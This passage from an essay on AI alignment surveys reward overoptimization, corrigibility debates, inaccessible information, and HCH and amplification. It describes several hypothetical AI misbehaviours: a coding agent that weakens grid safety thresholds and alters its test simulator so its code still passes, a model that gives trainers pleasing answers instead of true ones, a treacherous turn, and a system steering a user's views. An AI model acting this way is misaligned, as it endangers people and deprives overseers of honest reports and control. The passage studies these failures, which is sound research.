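Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask when some restraint of this kind is unavoidable. They consider an agent that knows its environment thoroughly and maximizes a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. In one of their examples, a coding agent runs the software for an energy grid, and its objective rewards few outages and good results in simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger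 them. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes, leaving the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout, harm that an incompetent agent would be unlikely to cause.

They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $v$, which is no higher than what a policy that knows nothing would achieve. Let $\epsilon$ be a level slightly above what the agent would achieve by maximizing an arbitrary objective, and let $p$ be the highest average chance of its being able to bring about any particular outcome. To avoid catastrophe, the objective must carry at least this many bits of information about what people want:

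$$\frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{\epsilon} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-\epsilon}\right]$$

The bracket grows as a safe outcome becomes harder to identify. The factor $1/p$ appears because the agent may be unable to reach any given safe outcome, so the objective has to identify many alternatives.

How alarming this is depends on the inputs. With $v=0.5$, $\epsilon=0.001$ and $p$ at one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which developers could easily supply. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for a coding agent, describing a single outcome might take terabytes and a safe objective might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

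The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. A second version lets the agent generalize perfectly within a group of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Real reward models generalize more than this. One that has learned to penalize leaving a frail woman alone overnight will probably penalize leaving a frail man alone too, at least somewhat. The result is therefore good evidence that a fixed objective can be dangerous in a very capable system, but weaker evidence about how much information would make it safe.

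Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information an objective is allowed to carry, optimizing some objective within that limit to the right degree beats the best policy chosen without any information. This requires that policies which looked equally good beforehand sometimes turn out not to be. The law doesn't identify the right degree of optimization, so developers have to find it by experiment.

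### Overoptimization in experiments

Overoptimization means optimizing a learned score so hard that true value falls while the score rises. It is difficult to study with people because they can't judge every stage of a training run. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a "gold" reward model in place of people. They optimized policies against proxy reward models and tracked the gold score as each policy moved away from its starting point. The gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from that point, then levelled off or fell as the policy moved further away.

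Larger policies performed better overall and gained less from the optimization than smaller ones, but their gold scores peaked at about the same distance from the initial policy. In that setup, the KL penalty could keep a policy from going too far, but at a given distance it raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score.

A later paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), reports the same pattern for methods that train no separate reward model. It uses GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality, and the results fit the curve that earlier researchers had found for ordinary RLHF:

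$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

For any $\alpha$ and $\beta$, this curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. A policy optimized that far has lost everything it gained. Models often exploit a judge's bias toward long answers, but correcting for length didn't fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

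These curves left open how far more feedback would move the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use. Their theory treats training as a search for the best of many random draws from a bell curve. $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ different responses, and the expected value of the best of $N$ draws grows only with the square root of $\log N$. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, the policy is optimizing harder than the data can support.

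To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to judge up to 300,000 pairs of responses, and trained proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on its choices. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. It implies that extra data add very little. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would raise the achievable gain by about 9%, and doubling the gain would require raising the original number of comparisons to the fourth power.

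All three studies treat a model's judgement as the truth, so they miss any error that the model shares with the proxies. People's systematic errors may also differ from those a small network makes when it copies a large one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit the feedback process. If that continues, a reward model that was good enough for one system may not be good enough for its successor.

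### Getting one property right

Shah asks for much less than a model of human values. In the comments on *Recursive Quantilizers II*, he argued that any case for safety depends on some property that the system keeps as it learns, modifies itself or builds a successor. He was pessimistic about making human values that property, since they are so complex that even people couldn't get them right. One alternative was corrigibility, a system's disposition to accept correction and help people keep control of it. The property has to hold in unusual conditions, so corrigibility that fails in a pandemic isn't enough. But developers can start with a cautious version, in which the system checks with people more often than it needs to, and relax it later.

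If corrigibility proves too hard, Shah suggests a safe policy in which the system acts only in situations on an approved list and otherwise does something dull and harmless. For the care plan, the list might include moving visits and choosing among carers the family already knows. If a question about medicines arose, the assistant would leave the plan alone and ring the daughter. Developers could train a classifier to recognize approved situations, test it hard and lengthen the list as they gain confidence. When this method falls short, the system turns down too many tasks, which is easy to notice and does little harm.

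Suppose 5% of decisions fall outside the list, and the assistant would get a tenth of those badly wrong, losing 200 units each time. Without a fallback, it loses an average of 1 unit per decision. Now suppose the classifier catches 98% of the decisions outside the list, and each use of the fallback loses 1 unit because of the delay. If the assistant would get a tenth of the missed cases wrong, the average loss drops to about 0.07 units. If it would get all of them wrong, the average loss is about 0.25 units. That is possible because Shah proposes that the classifier share most of its network with the assistant, so a single error could affect both.

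Shah wants developers to treat safety methods and feedback models the same way, by noticing when one is failing, fixing it and carrying on. A system that is good enough for now can then help build its successor. He accepts that this isn't a complete answer, because it works only while developers can still fix the problem. It fails in a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until people can no longer stop it.

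### The basin of corrigibility

Christiano's claim that corrigibility has a wide basin of attraction is the main reason to think approximate corrigibility could be enough. He argues that a roughly corrigible system helps people find its faults, including the ways in which it isn't fully corrigible, and doesn't resist repair, so it becomes more corrigible over time. Values don't obviously work like this. If a system gives slightly too much weight to saving money, correcting it would be a change for the worse by its own standards, so it would have a reason to avoid the correction.

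Suppose each round of correction removes half of a system's remaining error and accidentally adds 0.01 of new error. An error of 0.2 falls to 0.11, then to 0.065, and settles near 0.02. An initial error of 0.4 settles at the same level. The error shrinks this way only while the system cooperates with correction. A system that understands helpfulness as keeping its users satisfied might accept every correction while making sure that it gets very few. It would look helpful in most conversations, but it is outside the basin of starting points from which correction leads to a low error.

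Demski uses the same picture for his own scheme. If people put in very little knowledge before the system starts improving itself, he expects nonsense. With a moderate amount, the system might get on the right track, but there is a high risk that it becomes capable and malign. Only above some higher level would it reliably fall into the basin of corrigibility. A moderate amount of knowledge may therefore be more dangerous than very little. Neither he nor Shah had a way to measure where the basin begins.

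Demski also doubted that corrigibility is as modest a target as it appears. A corrigible system has to be cautious about whether its values are right and whether it is really corrigible. He saw corrigibility as not trusting any value function that people specify at a fixed level, which makes it hard to define without the learning at all levels that he was proposing. He expected most approximate notions of helpfulness to have problems such as manipulation. Shah agreed that corrigibility has to hold at every level but thought ordinary training might still produce it.

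### Whether "probably fine" adds up

Shah wrote that if a system learned an adequate notion of being helpful or corrigible, we would probably be fine. Demski replied that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tended to take "we're probably fine" as a strong sign that they weren't. He later said he shouldn't have spoken for his colleagues.

He worried partly about systems only slightly more intelligent than any human. If such a system had somewhat wrong values, it could gradually shift what people want or steer safety research in its favor. Society also rewards small advantages disproportionately, so a system slightly better than any human author could earn a fortune and have great influence on readers. Shah asked why the most powerful people in history hadn't been an existential risk, given that many had values we now find horrifying. Demski answered that they lived in less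 risky times and hadn't grown up inside an AI laboratory.

Shah's main objection was that Demski had started from a system already misaligned and deployed. Before deployment, developers can inspect the system's reasoning, try it on hypothetical situations and use earlier systems to examine it. Shah thought that any bad optimization that got past these checks would probably have little effect on the system's behavior, since developers would otherwise have caught it. Demski thought they might miss it, because the checks could fail on a system more intelligent than its developers realized.

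He also objected to the phrase "it's probably fine" itself. In a good safety culture, he argued, people give an actual probability or say what further research would justify more confidence, rather than resting an argument on that phrase. Without such a rule, he thought, people drift towards whatever they can get away with. His point is partly arithmetical. If a plan has twenty independent steps that all have to go well, and each has a 95% chance of doing so, the whole plan has only a 36% chance of working.

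Shah agreed that "probably fine" wasn't enough evidence by itself and said it was an offhand remark in a newsletter with limited space. The result of the calculation is also very different if the steps are safeguards and any one of them is enough. Three independent checks that each miss a fault 5% of the time will all miss it about once in 8,000 cases. Shah's inspections and tests are meant to work this way, whereas Demski was thinking of a chain of assumptions that all have to hold. Most real plans contain both. The checks are also unlikely to be independent, because a system clever enough to fool one may well fool the others.

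Demski and Shah also disagreed about how suspicious developers should be. Demski's attitude was close to a security mindset, which assumes an adversary will find any weakness. Shah thought ordinary caution might be enough, because the aim is to avoid building an adversary. He may be right about a system that training has only slightly distorted, but the overoptimization experiments show that a search can exploit a weakness in the reward model even if no one meant to build an adversary.

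### Precision and the long-run future

Good-enough values are easier to accept for a care plan, which the family can change next month, than for a system that will shape the future for centuries. The fragility of value argument holds that human values have many parts, and that a future that gets nearly all of them right but omits one could lose almost everything worth having. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result makes part of this argument plausible, because a powerful optimizer drives whatever its objective omits to a minimum.

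How much value is lost depends on how the parts combine. Suppose there are ten parts, and the future has nine in full and none of the tenth. It would have 90% of the possible value if the parts add, but none if they multiply. If they multiply, even a future with 90% of every part would have only 35% of the possible value.

An outcome seems to lose all its value if nobody in it is conscious, even if everything else about it is right. One speaker in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* wouldn't mind if an AI decided that happy people should live as computer emulations, because what people are made of seems irrelevant to the value of their lives. But the speaker would be horrified by a world full of figures that acted as if they were having fun but experienced nothing. The speaker suspects that an AI could learn the difference. People don't have a precise concept of happiness for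 it to copy, but a trillion varied examples might rule out every error that matters and leave only harmless variations.

The other speaker thinks an AI would easily learn a roughly human concept of happiness, even without labelled examples, and that things might turn out all right if it aimed at that concept. But he doubts that training on ratings would make it do so. He expects the system to end up aiming at the rating process itself, which more ratings wouldn't fix. If he is right, imprecision in our values is less dangerous than a system that understands those values but pursues something else.

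Those who give priority to correction reply that a system's initial values don't need to be precise if people can keep improving them. Suppose one system permanently secures 95% of the possible value. Another starts at 60%, but people remove a tenth of the remaining shortfall each decade. The second overtakes the first after about two hundred years, which is a short time if the future is long. On this view, early developers should worry less about getting a system's values exactly right and more about whether people will still be able to change them.

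However, people can correct the shortfall only if they continue to recognize it. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Christiano estimated that failure to align AI makes the future 10% to 20% worse in expectation, using alignment to mean only that a system is trying to do what people want. But he was also worried about how people work out what they want. AI systems will change how people talk to each other and think about such questions, and he didn't expect humanity to get many attempts at answering them. A society that settled on a wrong answer would probably be content with it, and there would be nobody outside that society to suggest trying again.

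## Matching what bounded human reasoning could achieve

People may have nobody better to consult than themselves, so the bounded-reasoning standard requires a method only to match what they could achieve, even if that is not very good. This sounds easier than capturing human values exactly, but "could" covers several abilities, and a method may match one and fall short of the others.

### Three versions of the standard

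Suppose the mother has fallen twice in a month, both times when she got up at night. The daughter thinks about it one evening and decides on a sleeping tablet. If she had a week and a pharmacist's help, she would learn that sleeping tablets make older people unsteady. She and the pharmacist would decide that her mother should stay in her chair unless a carer is there, since that should mean the fewest falls. If a neighbour then pointed out that her mother could avoid every fall by never standing up, they would see at once that the number of falls was the wrong measure. They would choose a daily walk with a carer, although it might mean another fall.

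| Version of the standard | Whose judgement the method has to match | Plan it favours |
|---|---|---|
| The actual evaluator | The daughter's, that evening | Sleeping tablet |
| The evaluator with more time and help | The daughter's, after a week with the pharmacist | Staying in the chair |
| Demski's version | People's, once nobody can state a further improvement | Daily walk |

Each judge would rank the other two plans lower, so an assistant that recommends any one of them meets one version of the standard and fails the others. Ordinary RLHF trains toward the evening judgement, because it fits a reward model to whatever evaluators approved. Schemes that give evaluators AI help, such as HCH and debate, are meant to produce something like the judgement reached after the week with the pharmacist.

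Demski told a reader that he wanted a theory on which nobody could expect to find a better mechanism. Anyone who could say what a rival mechanism did better could tell the system, and the system would take it into account. To put this as an equation, let $J$ be a way of judging and $I(J)$ the way of judging that people reach after making every correction $J$ endorses. The aim is then a $J^*$ for which

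$$I(J^*) = J^*$$

Joel Saarinen, who works on value learning, similarly interprets the equilibrium in Demski's proposal as the level at which further justification makes no meaningful difference. The equation may have several solutions, and people with different starting points may reach different solutions.

On a weak reading, the system only has to adopt an improvement when somebody states it. An assistant that recommends the sleeping tablet would pass until the pharmacist spoke up. Demski instead wants the system to reason as if it already had the feedback that better-equipped people would give.

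### Ideal advisers and the people they advise

Moral philosophers have long used improved judges to define what is right or good. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, has no personal stake or passion in the matter and is consistent, but is otherwise a normal person. In 1986 Peter Railton replaced the observer with an improved version of the person concerned. He held that something is good for a person if a fully informed version of them would want their actual self to want it. In his example, a dehydrated traveller called Lonnie craves milk, but an informed Lonnie would want him to choose clear liquids. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith required the improved self to be fully rational as well, and he expected fully rational people to converge on the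 same advice.

Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, finds part of the appeal of full-information theories undeniable, because they make a person's good depend on something in that person. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition behind them as a constraint that the ends by which we judge someone's life must not be completely alien to that person's own ends.

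Critics doubt that a fully informed adviser would satisfy the constraint. Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the whole approach is unworkable. To compare life in a monastery with life on the stage, an adviser would have to know what it is like to live each one. If she lived them one after the other, the first would change how she experienced the second. If she forgot each life before starting the next, she would still have to recover all the memories at the end and judge them from a single point of view. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, Sobel writes that our limits "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Murphy compares this with a familiar complaint that the imaginary choosers in John Rawls's theory of justice are too detached from any particular life to choose at all.

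Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, questions the common view that people could judge their options well if they had enough information about all of them at once. Taking in so much would change a person, and she asks why the actual person should defer to the changed one. If the mother knew in detail how her illness will progress, she might become so frightened or resigned that she no longer cared which carer came in the morning. It isn't obvious that her preferences in that state should speak for the woman who now brightens when Maria arrives. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, believes that the only coherent version of Railton's view can avoid the objection.

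The bounded-reasoning standard avoids part of the problem because it requires only improvements that people can reach, so nobody has to live every possible life. But even a week with a pharmacist changes someone a little, and years of help from AI systems might change them a great deal.

Christiano addressed this question in the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He defines a person's actual preferences as the ones they would most want an AI to satisfy. He accepts that what someone would say after reflection could differ from these preferences, for instance if the reflecting self were selfish and opposed to the present one. He still thinks some idealized process of reflection is the best mechanism anyone can hope to find, because people could build any better idea into it. This argument is very close to Demski's reasoning about improvements.

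Rawls's own method, reflective equilibrium, needs no adviser. People compare their principles with their judgements about particular cases and revise whichever seems less secure until the two fit together. The neighbour's remark works this way, since the judgement about the mother stuck in her chair overturns the principle that fewer falls are better. The usual objection is that a good fit proves little about the starting point, because someone who begins with cruel convictions may revise them into a coherent system that is just as cruel.

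### Extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known proposal for giving an AI an improved human judgement as its goal. Yudkowsky defines this goal as what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition.

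Most questions are harder than this, and Yudkowsky describes three ways an extrapolation can go wrong. Spread means the result is unpredictable. Muddle means the person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Fred would agree about the diamond immediately. Other conclusions might seem obvious to him only after long education, and he would find some incomprehensible.

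Without distance, the bounded-reasoning standard has no way to measure how far an improved judgement has moved from the person it is meant to represent. Yudkowsky wants positive instructions to weaken with distance much faster than warnings do. Suppose our extrapolated selves are so distant that we can't understand them, and they would very probably attach a huge value to cheesecake. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it may be a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. When spread and muddle grow too great, the system should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down in a controlled way rather than guess.

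Yudkowsky also warns against using the idea in ordinary life. A human helper shouldn't go beyond what a friend would readily agree to, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering with others for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a human helper should accept his decision. Yudkowsky thinks a powerful AI needs different precautions, because he sees little moral difference between shooting Fred and granting a wish that will kill him.

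### Information that people cannot check

Even with improved judgement, people may be unable to use some of the information an AI system has. Christiano (2020), in *Inaccessible Information*, considers a model that predicts what Alice will say next and may build a detailed representation of her thoughts to do so. People can check its predictions against what she says, but they can't check a report of what she is thinking.

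He calls information accessible if people can verify it using other accessible information, or if a model trained on verifiable answers happens to provide it as well. Everything else is inaccessible, though the distinction is one of degree. People can check what appears on a bank statement but perhaps not how much money they really control, and they can more easily tell whether an argument convinces them than whether it is correct. In the mother's case, an assistant might learn to predict what the nurses will write in their notes, and might represent how much pain she is in to do so. Once she can no longer describe her pain, nobody can check whether a report of it is correct.

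Asking the model isn't enough, because training can produce two kinds of answerer. One reports what the model's internal representation implies about the mother's pain. The other gives the answer it predicts will most please the trainers. The second can pass any test the trainers devise, if the model understands the test. It may even score higher than the first, since the truth sometimes looks slightly wrong to people. Christiano suspects that the second is also simpler to learn, because it doesn't require a new way to translate internal representations into words.

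He suggested several ways to favour the honest answerer. Engineers might look inside the model for signs of strategic answering, or use an earlier version of the model to help check a later one. Honest reporting may also take slightly less computation, because a strategic answerer must work out the truth and then decide what to say. In 2020 he knew of no approach that made real progress on the problem in theory, and he didn't expect amplification or debate to solve it on their own.

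### The argument that no safe method could do better

Demski hoped that his own scheme would get further, because it allows any change to the reasoning process that counts as an improvement. If it too failed to use some information, he argued in *Recursive Quantilizers II*, no robustly aligned method could use it. His argument has these steps:

1. A robustly aligned method uses only reasoning that people would approve after improving their judgement as far as they could.
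2. A method like recursive quantilization adopts all the reasoning that those people would approve.
3. If such a method can't use some information, then no approved reasoning permits its use.
4. Any method that does use the information relies on unapproved reasoning, so it isn't robustly aligned.

Whether a robustly aligned assistant must use approved reasoning depends on what "robustly aligned" means. If it means using only approved reasoning, the requirement is true by definition, and a rival that did more good by other means would not count against the argument. If it means reliably producing good outcomes, approval may not be necessary. Suppose an assistant correctly notices a pattern in the mother's movements that comes a day before a fall, but can't explain it to anyone. Sending a carer early would help her even if nobody could approve the reasoning. Demski could answer that nobody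 can distinguish this assistant from one that is mistaken or has other aims. That is a good reason not to rely on it, but it doesn't prove that relying on it would turn out badly.

People also approve of using things they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it works, because they could see what it did. With improved judgement, people might likewise approve of the warnings about falls because of their track record, so a safe method could use more than transparent reasoning. But a track record helps only where people eventually see the result, so it would support the warnings about falls but not the reports about pain.

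The claim that the method adopts all approved reasoning describes an ideal. Demski says his scheme would have failed if people considered HCH the correct ideal of reasoning and recursive quantilization couldn't approximate it. A real method might leave information unused because it was badly built or stopped early, and its failure to find an approved use wouldn't show that none exists. The argument also assumes that improving people's judgement leads to one set of approvals. If it can lead to several, one group of improved judges may permit reasoning that another would forbid.

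The argument does support the weaker conclusion that if people had exhausted the improvements they could recognize, they would have no good grounds for choosing a rival that used the remaining information.

### A theorem about accurate and trusted systems

There may be no point at which people run out of improvements to suggest. Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove a result that bears on this. They use three definitions:

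- Accuracy: the system may answer "don't know", but every other answer it gives is correct.
- Trust: the members of some group assume that the system is accurate.
- Human-level reasoning: whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

They prove that no system can have all three properties. Let $A$ be a system that judges whether computer programs always halt, meaning that they finish on every input. Let $G$ be a program that runs $A$ on $G$'s own code, then loops forever if $A$ answers "always halts" and halts at once otherwise. The answer "always halts" would be wrong if $A$ gave it, so an accurate $A$ never gives it, and $G$ always halts. Anyone who assumes that $A$ is accurate can therefore prove that $G$ always halts, but $A$ itself can only answer "don't know".

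This simple version assumes that $A$ always responds and uses no randomness, but the full proof for halting drops both assumptions. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning and to searching a network. A search problem can have a fixed-length proof that people can follow, but an accurate and trusted system must abstain on it unless it runs for almost as many steps as the network has points. Even if a system that always finishes only has to estimate the probability of halting to within 0.25, there is a program that provably halts with a probability of at least 99% and on which the system always abstains.

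A trusted system that never errs therefore cannot meet the bounded-reasoning standard on its strictest reading, which requires the system to match people on every question. The same argument affects Demski's version. People could tell $A$ that $G$ halts, and engineers could build a successor that includes this fact. But as Panigrahy and Sharan point out, someone could then write a new program that consults the successor. People can always state another correction to a system of this kind, so no such system is ever finished. A method could still adopt each correction as it arrived.

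The human proof assumes that $A$ is accurate and fails if $A$ makes mistakes, so the theorem doesn't show that people reason better than machines. The unsolved problems are worst cases that refer to the system that has to solve them. An assistant could abstain on all of them and still manage a care plan well. The theorem also doesn't concern inaccessible information, because people can prove the answer that the system can't give.

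### The physician of 1840

Demski thought that if a method like his could solve the problems of AI safety, "we'd be set". That follows only if the best reasoning people are capable of is enough to make things go well.

A physician in 1840 might dissect bodies in the morning and deliver babies in the afternoon. He washes his hands with soap, reads current books and consults the best doctors he knows, who attribute childbed fever to bad air or the patient's constitution. He reasons as well as anyone around him, but he still carries the disease from corpses to his patients. In 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors in Vienna wash their hands in a chlorine solution. Deaths in his clinic fell from about 11% of mothers in 1846 to just over 1% in 1848.

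The physician had no reason to expect that his clean hands would kill anyone, but that did not protect his patients. A method that meets the bounded-reasoning standard may likewise cause harm that bounded reasoning could not foresee. An ideal adviser with full information would have told the physician to use chlorine, so theories like Railton's, which rely on such an adviser, stay closely tied to what is good for people. But nobody can consult that adviser. The bounded standard uses a judge whom people can at least partly consult, but it does not guarantee that the judge's conclusions will be good for them.

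Whether the physician met the standard depends again on what "could" means. In 1795 Alexander Gordon, a doctor in Aberdeen, reported that doctors and midwives carried childbed fever between patients, and recommended washing. A physician with more time to read might have found his book. Semmelweis had no theory of germs, but he noticed that far more women died in the clinic that trained doctors, who dissected bodies, than in the one that trained midwives, who didn't. A careful person could have made a similar comparison in 1840 if the hospitals had kept suitable records.

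The best reasoners also run experiments. Suppose the physician can think of twenty changes to his practice. One would save 15 lives a month and each of the others would cause one extra death a month, but he doesn't know which is which. A change picked at random has an expected value of $(15-19)/20 = -0.2$ lives a month, so he has no reason to adopt any particular one for good. But if he could recognize the good change after a month's trial, trying all twenty would result in a net four extra deaths, and keeping the good one would more than make up for them the following month. A method that always picks the option with the strongest case would never run these trials. The trials also raise ethical questions that this arithmetic leaves out.

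### Rivals that use what people cannot check

Experiments take time and competitors may not wait, so an unsafe method might win even if no safe method could do better. Christiano compares the danger to that facing a company that makes every decision by testing easily measured results. The company would let its code decay, use up its customers' goodwill and become unable to hire, because the tests measure none of these. AI systems limited to what people can verify might lose to less constrained rivals in much the same way.

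He thinks this becomes a safety problem if people care about facts they can't check, if knowing those facts gives a competitive advantage, and if some systems can use that knowledge to gain influence. The odds favour dangerous rivals over human flourishing, because almost any long-term goal that training can instil is enough to make a rival dangerous, while people can flourish only if one particular quantity, how well things are really going for them, is accessible.

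Christiano hopes the strategy-stealing assumption provides an answer. Its name comes from an argument about games in which both players have the same moves and an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a winning strategy in such a game, because the first player could make any move and then follow that strategy. Christiano's assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, people with similar resources have a comparable strategy that gains them about as much influence, which they can use as they like. If this holds, people who start with 99% of the world's resources should end up with about 99% of the influence.

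If people's resources grow only slightly more slowly than their rivals', the rivals will take a long time to overcome such a lead. At growth rates of 5% a year for people and 7% for the rivals, the rivals catch up after about 240 years. At 10% and 20%, they catch up after only 53. If inaccessible information becomes more valuable as systems become more capable, the gap in growth rates may widen quickly.

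Wei Dai saw a tension in the assumption, because a system that respects its users' mistakes will compete badly and people can't copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that by short-term preferences he meant such things as acquiring resources, staying in control and being well informed, as people would understand them on reflection. The deployed system would learn these preferences from an even more capable overseer that knew which resources would prove useful. People could then benefit from plans they could never have made, but the overseer would have to recognize which plans really leave them in control, and that may be inaccessible information. Christiano concedes that a suitable strategy is of little use unless people can identify it. He also worries that some people will hand their resources to unaligned systems because it seems like a good idea at the time.

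One reviewer of his work on inaccessible information was more pessimistic, thinking that safe systems would probably always perform somewhat worse than unsafe ones. The reviewer put more hope in people using a period when aligned systems have been deployed, and dangerous ones have not, to build defences. If the reviewer is right, meeting the bounded-reasoning standard would protect people only if somebody also stopped others from deploying dangerous systems.

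### Drift, manipulation and the choice of judge

The process that improves people's judgement can also corrupt it. Suppose the daughter spends a month discussing her mother's care with an adviser who manages budgets, and comes to see familiar carers as a luxury. If the adviser had been a hospice nurse, she might have come to see tidy accounts as a luxury instead. Everything either adviser told her could be true, and she could endorse every change in her view. A system optimising for her approval could therefore get it just by choosing which truths she heard and in what order.

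If the daughter judged at the end whether she had improved, she would be using the standards she had just acquired, so safeguards from outside the process are better. Several advisers with different aims could work with her separately, and she could treat any question on which they led her to different conclusions as unsettled. She could also write down beforehand which kinds of persuasion she objects to, and other people could examine how the assistant chose what to tell her. Yudkowsky's distance provides another check, because a conclusion she would have rejected a month earlier, even after a full explanation, needs much stronger support before anyone acts on it.

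A system may also predict what improved people would decide without gathering them together. This takes fewer resources and avoids the risk that participants will be flattered during the discussion. But people then have to know that the prediction is accurate, and they can test that directly only by letting some of the discussions take place.

Someone also has to choose whose judgement to improve. In 1840s Vienna, the professors and the midwives would have started with different experience and might have reached different conclusions about the two clinics. The daughter, her brother and their mother might still disagree after any amount of help. Yudkowsky's proposal includes everyone and looks for coherence, which depends on how many people share a wish and how strong and settled it is. A firm, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. This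 rule is reasonable, but it is also a choice about fairness that would benefit people who are sure of themselves.

### Decisions that people can reverse

A more cautious use of the standard limits it to decisions whose errors people can notice and undo. If the assistant chooses the wrong carer, the family can change the rota next week, so it may be enough that nobody who reasoned well would have expected a problem. Selling the mother's house would leave her unable to go home, so that decision needs further evidence or has to be made by the people who will live with the result. Shah's proposal that a system do something dull and harmless outside a list of approved situations would fit this rule well if the list were based on which mistakes people can correct.

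The restriction provides much of the missing connection to outcomes, because when the method fails, people find out, recover, and use what they learn to improve the next decision. Even the physician's error was reversible in the sense that the hospital could change its practice once somebody compared the figures, but it was irreversible for the women who had died. The rule therefore has to specify whose losses count and how much loss people will accept while they learn.

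Sometimes no reversible option exists. If the mother breaks her hip, operating and waiting both have permanent effects. Small reversible changes can also add up to a permanent one. Each month the assistant might arrange for a carer to take over one more task, such as making the tea or buttoning a cardigan, and the family could cancel any of these arrangements the following week. After a year the mother may no longer be able to do the tasks herself.

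## Amplification as a definition of better human judgement

A week with a pharmacist is an arbitrary amount of help. Christiano wanted a definition of improved judgement that he could state exactly, so he defined it using only the person. Suppose the daughter has an hour to answer a question and a machine that answers anything she types. It returns the answer she would give if she had an hour and the same machine. This amounts to letting her consult copies of herself, who can consult further copies. Christiano named this process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", in *Humans consulting HCH* (2016).

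If the question is whether her mother should take a daily walk, she might ask how often people in her mother's condition fall when a carer walks with them, how quickly someone that age loses strength from sitting all day, and how much her mother enjoys going out. The copy who gets the question about strength can spend her whole hour on it and hand any part she can't answer to further copies. No one thinks for longer than an hour, but all the copies in the tree may together do centuries of thinking.

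### What researchers use HCH for

For some purposes HCH is a philosophical attempt to make the vague idea of a person's enlightened judgement precise. Christiano called it "our best precisely specified model" of that idea, but also "pretty problematic". One test is whether it fits our intuitions, and we would expect an enlightened judgement about a question to answer that question. Joe Collman, an alignment researcher, argued that a debate judge who cares deeply about the world might reward vital information on some other subject, such as a cure for a cancer. Similarly, a copy in HCH asked about the mother's shoes might decide that the person at the top urgently needs to hear about her heart.

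HCH can also serve as a target for engineers because it describes a procedure, whereas Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition describes the result people want but not how to produce it. Supporters of HCH then have to show that the procedure has the properties people want.

Computer scientists can treat HCH as a model of computation by replacing the person with a simple procedure of known ability and asking which problems a tree of such procedures could solve. Demski used this approach to compare HCH with logical induction, a formal method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. He saw no reason to expect HCH to have logical induction's rationality guarantees by default, though the people in the tree might supply some of them by reasoning carefully.

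Estimates of how much a real tree could do are guesses. One defender thought that ten levels of people, each with a day to think and ten questions to ask, might get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, provided they could refer each other to long documents. That would take about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. A sceptic answered that a day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus.

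### A definition with several solutions

If $H(q; M)$ is the person's answer to question $q$ when she can consult $M$, then HCH has to satisfy

$$\mathrm{HCH}(q) = H(q;\ \mathrm{HCH})$$

HCH appears on both sides, so the equation may have more than one solution. If the daughter always passes her question on unchanged and repeats the reply, any answer satisfies the equation. An answer so persuasive that everyone who reads it repeats it would also satisfy the equation. Defenders of HCH accept this and that somebody would have to rule out the bad solutions.

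Giving each question a budget removes the ambiguity. A person with a budget of zero answers alone, and everyone else can consult only people with a smaller budget:

$$\mathrm{HCH}_0(q) = H(q), \qquad \mathrm{HCH}_n(q) = H(q;\ \mathrm{HCH}_{n-1})$$

Demski recommends either a budget of this kind or a random chance of stopping at each question. If each question that continues leads to three more, the tree is certain to end only if the chance of stopping is at least two-thirds. Demski adds that finite trees are closer to what careful training would produce.

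### Iterated amplification

Nobody can copy the daughter, so Christiano proposed approximating HCH with a trained model. Amplification improves a person's judgement by letting them delegate parts of a question to AI assistants, and iterated amplification does this repeatedly:

1. Engineers train a model to answer simple questions as the person would.
2. The person takes a harder question, splits it into parts, puts the parts to the model and combines the replies into an answer.
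3. Engineers train a new model to give such answers directly, without the person.
4. The person uses the new model as her assistant, and the cycle repeats.

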